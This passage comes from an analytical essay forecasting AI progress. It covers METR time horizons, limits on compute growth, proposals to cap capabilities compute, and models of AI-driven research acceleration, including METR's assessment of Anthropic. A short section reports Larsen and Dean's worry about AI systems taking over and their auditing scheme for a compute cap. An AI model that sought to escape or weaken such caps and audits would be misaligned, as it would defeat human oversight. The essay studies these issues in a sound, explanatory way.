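| Horizon after the odds improve by half | 6 hours | about 230 hours |

In the left-hand column, the model masters shorter tasks before longer ones, and a task can go from nearly impossible to routine within a couple of years. In the right-hand column, the model gets better at short and long tasks together. In the last row, its success rate on four-hour tasks rises only from 50% to 60%, but its time horizon rises from 4 hours to 230. In a field like the one in the right-hand column, we would learn very little about what the model can do from a time horizon that doubles every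 few months, and the average success rate would be a better measure.

The finding limits how far METR's trend can be generalized but doesn't contradict it. AI may be improving quickly at ordinary office work too. But a forecaster can't conclude from a one-week software horizon that AI can do week-long tasks in most jobs half the time, because in many jobs length isn't what makes a task hard.

### Training on what a computer can check

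Developers also train models to do the kind of software tasks that can be scored automatically, because reinforcement learning needs a reward and passing tests provides one easily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It cautions that work without such a check may not have sped up in the same way. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that models take without external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

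METR keeps some tasks private and, when it tests open models, uses only providers that retain no data, so that developers can't simply train on the answers. It can't stop developers from training on thousands of similar tasks, and has no reason to, since a model that learns programming this way does get better at programming. But such training makes it doubtful that results for software generalize to other fields. METR did find similar exponential trends in several other fields, at different levels, though those fields also tend to have answers that are easy to score.

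Even within software, real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In its 2025 paper, METR found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite. In later work, agents scored substantially lower when people judged their whole output instead of running an automatic test. A program can pass its tests and still be badly documented or hard for colleagues to maintain.

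Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, quantifies the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. By converting ECI scores into METR's units, he estimates that the best model would have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September 2026. The central estimates for real internal work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the estimated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compares the two measures for the same model, he still finds gaps of 33 and 41 times.

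Part of this gap comes from how the two figures were produced. The 26.7 hours were converted from another index, in a range where METR's own measurements had become unreliable. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a tenth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague, a model has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which halves the horizon on the GPT-5 curve above. If a fifth are impossible, even a perfect model only just reaches 80%. METR removes such tasks from its suite, but they are common in workplaces. Still, ordinary differences in method are unlikely to explain a factor of 33, and METR's own results on messy tasks also suggest that some of the gap is real.

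If the gap were constant, the doubling time would stay the same and models would just reach a given length of real task later. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is only about one expected doubling, so this is thin evidence so far. Employees may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would keep the measured success rate down. But another year of slower growth would be a strong reason to doubt that the benchmark trend applies to real work.

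### Tasks that need judgement

METR added work of this kind to its November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose these tasks because they resemble parts of AI research, where someone has to decide which question is worth pursuing before there is anything to check.

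Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan describes AI as a normal technology, welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take months to show. Yet the same models can complete a week's worth of well-specified programming. This contrast is consistent with the results of Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work.

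The results come from a few tasks and rely partly on the opinions of METR's staff, who may hold evaluations to a high standard because they design them professionally. The results also cannot yet show a trend. If no attempt succeeds, the fitted curve never crosses 50%, and a model that narrowly fails gets the same score as one that fails badly. To find out whether judgement improves exponentially, slowly or hardly at all, METR would need to compare several generations of models, using either tasks that current models sometimes pass or graders who give partial credit.

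## What could slow the growth of computing power

All the capability trends so far come from years when developers had several times more compute each year than the last. The forecast's fourth premise is that this growth will last. Past forecasts show how far to trust trend lines in general, but the growth of compute also depends on specific inputs, above all electricity, chips and money.

### How well trend lines have predicted technology

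Researchers can test a forecasting method by hindcasting. They pretend to be at some date in the past, fit the method to the data available then, and compare its forecasts with what followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for six formulas and 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. One formula is a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year. Another, proposed by Theodore Wright in 1936, makes cost depend on how many units manufacturers have produced so far:

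cost = B × (total units produced)^(−w)

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry. If production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law also implies that cost falls exponentially, at the rate w × g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's law was only slightly better and that the two laws usually err in the same direction.

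The difference could matter for AI if companies stopped increasing their spending on chips. Under Moore's law, chips would keep getting cheaper at the old rate, while under Wright's law their prices would fall more slowly. The historical data provide little evidence about which is right, because production rarely fell much in any of these industries.

Forecast errors grow quickly with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error rises by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error thus grows from a factor of two after 11 years to about five after 21.

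Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that each year's surprise shifts all later years. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

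The τ inside the bracket comes from surprises that accumulate after the forecast, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift. Farmer and Lafond compared this with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as predicted for forecasts further into the future, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They corrected the formula for this.

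They also found that fast-improving technologies are less predictable. AI chips' performance per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year. For a technology improving at that rate, their fitted relation gives a typical yearly deviation from trend of about 0.32 in the natural logarithm. The table applies the corrected formula to compute per dollar, assuming 16 years of past data. The outcome should fall inside the table's range about two times in three.

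| Years ahead | Growth on trend | Typical error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 1.4× | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| 5 | 7.3-fold | 3× | 2.5 to 22 |
| 10 | 54-fold | 5.7× | 9 to 310 |
| 20 | 2,900-fold | 19× | 160 to 54,000 |

Even the low end of the ten-year range is a large improvement, so it is reasonable to expect much cheaper chips, though the record doesn't support a precise date for any milestone. The real forecast errors are probably somewhat larger than estimated. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, and a forecaster at the start of that period couldn't have known which ones to leave out. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted beyond 11 years, though there is little data for forecasts that long.

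More importantly, these studies are about unit costs. Cheaper computing accounts for only about a fifth of the recent growth in training compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. The past reliability of cost trends is therefore little guide to how long investors will keep multiplying their budgets.

### The case for S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, takes the opposite view of trend lines. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, and that the ceiling is usually close by the time people notice the growth. On a logistic curve that has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by

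p / (1 − p)

When growth reaches 13% of its ceiling, the gap between its curve and an exponential is 15%, which Modis considers large enough for anyone to see. If the data still look exponential, growth must be below that point, so the ceiling must be at least seven times the present level.

That is only a lower limit. To get an upper limit, Modis argues that a process which has completed less than 10% of its growth can't yet have a serious impact on society. From US oil production, Moore's law and world population, he concludes that the ceiling is at most 14 times the level at which growth becomes socially important. If that held for training compute today, growth at 5× a year would reach the ceiling in 15 to 20 months.

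The rule about impact is the weak part of Modis's argument, and his own example of Moore's law contradicts it. The number of transistors on Intel's chips had doubled every two years since the early 1970s, so chips in 1992 had about a thousandth as many as those in 2012. Yet personal computers had already changed office work by 1992. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, but well over half of the people in those countries were online by 2022. Limits on particular supplies are a better guide to when the growth of compute will slow.

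### Electricity and building time

The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million US homes. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to measure how long they take to build, from when builders clear the land to when the site can draw a gigawatt. The typical time is 2.1 years, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years.

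*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives less encouraging figures. The shell of an ordinary US data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, but the average wait for power is four years. Part of the discrepancy comes from measuring from different starting points, since a developer may apply for a grid connection long before anyone clears the land. The gigawatt sites are also atypical, because their owners can choose places such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles.

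Power demand grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt, but it still grows very fast. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling each year, OpenAI alone would pass 30 gigawatts in mid-2028. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's total power, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The United States and China could accommodate much more, so electricity is likely to cause delay and expense there before it becomes an absolute limit.

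A two-year building time doesn't by itself prevent fast growth, because companies can build many sites at once. But they have to commit the money early. On the current trend, training compute rises 29-fold in 2.1 years, so a company must decide on a site long before it learns whether models trained with a tenth of that site's compute repay their cost.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes this the main reason to expect a slowdown. Investors who are unsure of the returns will expand in stages and wait for the results of each stage, and the wait lengthens as the stages grow:

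| What a laboratory must arrange | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

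Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year of delay. On a simple extrapolation from 2025, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but with these delays it would take until about 2035.

So far OpenAI has planned to speed up its spending on compute. The forecast started from yearly growth of 2.2× in that spending, and the company then planned to triple it in 2026. Strong revenue may explain this, since investors have less reason to wait when they can already see customers paying. Also, no laboratory has yet needed chip factories built on its behalf, so the longest lead times in the table have not yet applied.

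### Chips and memory

Those factories may set the tightest limit over the next few years. Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026), an investment firm's note to financial advisers, says that GPUs are scarce, memory prices are surging, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has effectively sold out its capacity. Apollo invests in this kind of infrastructure and has an interest in describing it as scarce, but rental prices also suggest a shortage. Renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30% more in spring 2026 than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

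The AI industry could easily afford more factories. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone would have covered the last three years of that investment. But a manufacturer that builds for a boom is left with idle factories if the boom ends, and chip designers and laboratories don't share that loss unless they commit to orders in advance. Time is the harder problem, because even if TSMC had responded to the 2026 shortage at once, upgraded factories would reach full production around 2028 and new ones in 2030 or 2031.

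Scarce memory can also slow growth. When memory prices rise, the same budget buys fewer complete systems, however cheap the arithmetic units are.

### Money and the share of the largest runs

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The hyperscalers, the cloud companies that do most of the building, have raised their investment by about 70% a year, which now takes up most of their operating profits. Each year, chips also deliver 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar as the year before. Together, these increases multiply the capacity added each year by about 2.5 (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth Epoch AI measures in chip sales.

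The largest training runs have grown twice as fast, at 5× a year, so their share of the world's compute doubles every year. The published estimates allow a rough calculation of when this must stop. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and the total had tripled during the year, so there were about 9 million in July, when xAI released Grok 4. At 40% utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, 9 million H100s perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 0.43% of that. The date at which doubling must end then depends on the largest share that one run could take:

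| Largest possible share | What it would mean | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Half the compute of a laboratory with OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 | Spring 2029 |
| 20% | Half the compute of a laboratory with 40% of the world's total | Early 2031 |
| 100% | All AI chips in the world on a single run for a year | Spring 2033 |

If the starting share or the limit is off by a factor of two, these dates move by only one year. For instance, training with 8-bit numbers would double the available operations and add a year. Total capacity is still growing slightly faster than 2.5× a year, which adds a few months. After the limit, the largest runs could grow no faster than the world's capacity, unless companies began to build faster. Developers may also choose to stop scaling up their runs before the limit, as Anthropic's recent use of fairly small runs suggests.

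Laboratories face a similar limit on their total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five laboratories with the most compute used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, other cloud customers, and uses such as recommending videos and advertisements. If the two companies start at 20% and their compute grows 4× a year while the world's stock grows 3×, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5× a year, they reach 80% in three.

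To keep growing 4× a year after that, the laboratories would need the whole industry to grow at that rate. With chips improving at 1.49× per dollar, spending would have to rise 2.7× a year:

| Year | AI capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion |

The last figure would be nearly a fifth of world output, which is a little over $100 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that such spending is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the growth of frontier compute slows within a few years. It would continue even with a constant budget, because companies would add to their stock of chips every year and buy better ones each time.

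### How long a training run can usefully last

Longer runs have contributed about 1.4× a year to the growth of training compute, and this source has a limit that more money can't remove. A developer who starts a run commits to the chips and methods of that day. One who waits can use better ones and may finish ahead. Suppose that the combined gain from hardware and algorithms is a factor of g a year. For a run of L years that has to end on a fixed date, the effective compute is proportional to

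L × g^(−L)

A longer training run has more time to compute, but to finish by the same date it must start earlier, with less advanced hardware and algorithms. The best length in years is 1 / ln g, where g is the combined yearly improvement factor for hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.35×, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training runs keep lengthening at their past rate, they will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

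The result depends heavily on algorithmic progress, which is the least certain of these quantities. If algorithms improve 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent best guess, the best length for a run would be only 4.6 months, and the trend would have passed that length in mid-2025. The calculation also assumes that a developer can't adopt better methods during a run.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the speed of the leading training systems rises about 160-fold between the one that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. That is 3.55× a year, and multiplying it by 1.4 for longer training runs gives almost exactly the 5× yearly trend in training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow by only 3.55× a year, doubling every six and a half months instead of every five, unless developers made up the difference with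 more chips.

### Text to train on

The supply of text limits what compute can achieve in pretraining and, less directly, compute itself. Under the Chinchilla rule, each fivefold increase in compute requires 2.2 times as much text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP about 820 trillion. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. People don't write 2.2 times as much each year, so developers who follow the rule must eventually run out of new human text.

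Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the penalty at 41 trillion tokens is about 0.022 for limited text and about 0.025 for limited model size. If the text stopped growing there, even an infinitely large model could remove only the second penalty, which is slightly more than half of the reducible loss. A few more years of growth would use up most of the benefit of further pretraining.

Developers can work around a shortage of human-written text by repeating good text, training on text written by models, or moving compute into reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and a way to score them instead of new human writing. The shortage could therefore change what developers use compute for without reducing how much they want. It would affect total demand more if these substitutes worked poorly, because a company has little reason to pay for a larger training run that brings almost no improvement.

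### The 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined power, chip production and other constraints together. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a run would be about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

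Companies have shown that willingness. The hardware is also roughly on schedule, since Colossus 2 could already carry out a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a twentieth of the target. If the largest site's computing power keeps growing 3.3× a year, a single site would reach the target in mid-2029. Known construction plans imply slower growth, which would put the date in late 2030. Linking several sites would make it possible to reach the target sooner.

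Actual training runs are harder to place on this path. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, they would need to grow 400-fold:

| Growth in training compute | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP reached |
|---|---|
| 5× a year | Spring 2029 |
| 3.6× a year (no longer runs) | Early 2030 |
| 2.5× a year (constant share of world compute) | Early 2032 |

The forecast still looks sound as a statement about what is feasible, but it is more doubtful as a prediction of what developers will do. Epoch AI made it before companies learned from the first reasoning models that they could also improve their systems by spending compute on things other than larger training runs. A laboratory with a hundred times more compute may now prefer many moderate runs and experiments to a single enormous run.

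### Demand for model output

Chips that are training models cannot also serve customers, whose demand for output is rising. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the growth of supply and demand, measured in tokens. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers together had both grown about tenfold in a year, while the world's capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4× a year. Even at Li's later figure of 4.6× for agents, the ratio of demand to supply would more than double each year.

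The levels of supply and demand are less clear than their growth rates. Epoch AI estimated how much AI programmers might want to use, based on usage at two companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day, and some engineers at Apple may spend $300 a day on AI. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could easily meet that demand if requests were short, since they could produce 20 billion tokens per second. For the long requests typical of agents, they could produce only 500 million, which may not be enough.

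Token counts are a poor measure of demand for compute, as Epoch AI stresses. A small model uses far less computing per token than a large one, and the automatic summaries in Google's search results add huge numbers of tokens that each take little computing. If the average model has become smaller, a tenfold rise in tokens may reflect a much smaller rise in compute. Prices have also changed over the period, and demand might be quite different at last year's prices.

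Companies' behaviour is firmer evidence of a shortage. Anthropic cut customers' quotas during busy hours and encouraged them to use its models at quieter times. It also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2025.

Such a shortage raises prices and gives investors a reason to build more, which weakens the argument that uncertain returns will deter them. Until that new capacity is ready, however, a laboratory that reserves chips for training gives up more revenue than before. Total computing power could therefore keep growing while a smaller share of it goes to training.

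### Deliberate limits

Governments or companies could also decide to slow down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that laboratories limit how much of their compute goes into making models more capable, and use the rest for customers and safety research. In their example, a company reduces the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and increases the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

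Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Reducing this research from 64% to 15% of a laboratory's compute is a 4.3-fold cut, which a laboratory whose total compute grows 4× a year would make up in 12 to 13 months. The cap would reduce research compute once without slowing its later growth, so for a longer delay, companies would have to keep lowering the cap or limit their total compute as well. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

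By the same arithmetic, a brief pause achieves little on its own. At 5× a year, training compute grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in most estimates of it. If only one company pauses, its competitors lose no growth.

A cap also needs enforcement. Under the proposal, each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. Sorting is the difficult part, because much safety research also makes models more capable, and a company could label its work to suit the limit. Larsen and Dean count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, which closes that loophole but also restricts some safety research. The auditor would also have to confirm that the company had no unlogged chips.

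Public control of compute is more practical because growth is concentrated in one country. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. American rules on permits, power connections or training could therefore slow most of the growth without a worldwide treaty. Ordinary procedures already slow it somewhat. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, longer than it takes to build a typical chip factory. Strict rules in one country would give companies a reason to build elsewhere, but few countries could supply tens of gigawatts of power at short notice.

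## Whether AI doing AI research could speed the growth up

Shortages of chips, power and money would slow the growth of AI, but AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. Better systems would do more research and produce still better systems, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. It could turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the level rises. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher who discussed it in 1985. They think a weak form of the loop is already running, since models help create the training data for their successors.

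### A model of research that feeds on itself

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and E research effort, which includes both the researchers' work and the compute for their experiments. A simple model is

growth rate of A = k × E × A^(−φ)

Here k is a constant and φ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If φ is 0, constant effort gives exponential growth forever. If φ is 0.5, effort has to double each time A quadruples to keep the growth rate constant.

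As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring and budgets. Once AI does it, better algorithms also raise E, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. If E grows in proportion to A^s, the formula becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(s − φ)

In the table, A always takes a year to double the first time:

| | s − φ = −0.25 | s − φ = 0 | s − φ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
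| Fifth doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Ninth doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 24.6 years | 10 years | 5.2 years |

Growth slows if φ is larger than s, stays exponential if they are equal, and becomes hyperbolic if s is larger. The right-hand column reaches infinity after 6.3 years. No real process does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn such a curve into an S-shape long before that point. Nobody knows where those frictions would begin for automated AI research.

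Growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law implies a φ of about 0.19 for chip density, low enough that growth would have been hyperbolic if denser chips had raised research effort in proportion. But the chips weren't doing the research, so making them denser didn't raise research effort in this way.

For AI, φ has to come from past growth in effort and efficiency. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which research effort is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose that a laboratory's research staff doubled every year and its compute for experiments quadrupled. Effort then grew 2.73× a year. If algorithmic progress was steady over that time, φ is ln 2.73 divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency. The last two columns assume that AI now does all the research and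 that the laboratory buys no more chips:

| Past gain in efficiency per year | φ | s − φ if only labour grows (s = 0.55) | s − φ if experiments get cheaper too (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.45 | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| 3× | 0.91 | −0.36 | +0.09 |
| 10× | 0.44 | +0.11 | +0.56 |

All three rates lie within the published estimates of algorithmic progress, so we can't tell from the model whether growth would slow or explode. It is equally unclear which of the last two columns is more realistic. Better algorithms let researchers repeat an old experiment with less compute, but if some ideas work only at large scale, testing them still takes a lot of compute.

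### The arguments for and against an explosion

Tom Davidson, who has modelled this loop with several co-authors, breaks it into three steps. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees recent evidence for each step. A moderate rise in capability has brought a large rise in labour. Progress has roughly doubled without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. Reinforcement learning also made progress easier than expected. Davidson still considers an explosion far from inevitable.

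William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They reason that AI research effort can grow much faster than the human research workforce, and their argument does not require hyperbolic growth. Kwa similarly argues that if AI laboratories triple their compute every year, the added compute would raise their research effort by a factor of 1.6 a year, even without extra labour from AI.

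The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained hyperbolic growth is a very strong assumption. Good ideas become harder to find, and a process that needs several inputs can stall for lack of one. Compute is the input most likely to run short, because even if an AI designs a new training method quickly, testing it still requires training a model. Under Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour with the same compute makes research only 3.5 times as fast.

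The formula may even overestimate the speed-up, because it assumes that extra labour helps at the same rate however far it outgrows compute. Davidson thinks the most plausible bottlenecks are those that appear later, and a doubling in speed is no evidence against them. The case for some acceleration is therefore much stronger than the case that it would keep causing further acceleration for long.

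### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark results for unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team examined whether capabilities were growing faster and how much of any change was due to AI.

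METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, based on benchmarks where the company made as much progress in the past year as in the two years to October 2025 (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR warns that messier work may not have sped up as much.

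The factor of two is a rough estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a jump alone a poor fit. But the pseudonymous post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well.

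The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

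Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, counts the chips used to run experiments, which training compute leaves out. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more of these chips. Counting the extra chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under 50%. By Greenblatt's formula, if research speed has doubled, labour accounts for less than half of the change once compute for experiments is only about 2.2 times what the old trend would have supplied. Some of that compute may be an indirect effect of AI, since Anthropic might not have bought it for slower researchers. Whether the acceleration came from labour or compute still matters for the feedback loop, because better algorithms produce more AI labour without the company having to buy more chips.

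AI assistance may also have played little part. Anthropic may have got the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents when OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, because the agents were not good enough yet. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's frontier should be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 and METR's view of late 2025, but it fits less well with METR's judgement about the current pace, which is based on evidence nostalgebraist could not see.

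Anthropic had come close to METR's conclusion in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

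After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic staff described early signs that this could change soon.

### How much faster the researchers work

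To double the speed of progress, AI must more than double the speed of researchers' work, because compute doesn't increase along with their labour. Using Greenblatt's formula, Kwa calculates that doubling the overall pace of research takes about 3.5 times the labour.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at 4 to 9 times because she starts from a doubling in capability growth. Training compute still contributes at its old rate, so algorithms must supply the whole increase. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms used to improve 10×, algorithmic progress must become 2.7 times as fast for the total to double on a logarithmic scale. Cotra also gives labour and compute equal weight, so the labour needed rises by the square of 2.7, or about 7 times. She suggests 10 times after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find during the acceleration.

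As a rough check, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the rest of their work has not sped up, Kwa's basic model gives a labour gain of √8, or 2.8. If AI code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the gain falls to about 2.1. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5. The data do rule out a strict bottleneck in the other half of the job, because code output could then never have more than doubled.

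Employees' own estimates are much higher. Anthropic's staff put their gain at about 4× in March 2026 and, by Cotra's account, now informally report about 12×. A wider METR survey of 349 technical workers found a median gain of 1.4× to 2× in the value of their work. Such estimates deserve little weight. In an earlier METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

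A randomised trial avoids this problem but has become difficult to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more and more developers refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI, so the results leave out those who expect to gain most from it. Developers who run several agents at once also can't say reliably how long each task took.

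METR therefore piloted a trial in which everyone used AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×.

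This evidence is cleaner than a survey's but narrower, because it compares one model with another and doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. Everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't inflate the result by taking on easy extra work. But METR chose the task, and choosing what to work on is a large part of research. The result also measures hours rather than quality, and if most improvements come early, a small difference in the final script can correspond to hours of work. Even if the 1.8× gain held for all research labour, Greenblatt's formula implies that research as a whole would speed up by only 1.4× with the same compute.

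### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), the safety report for its new model. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

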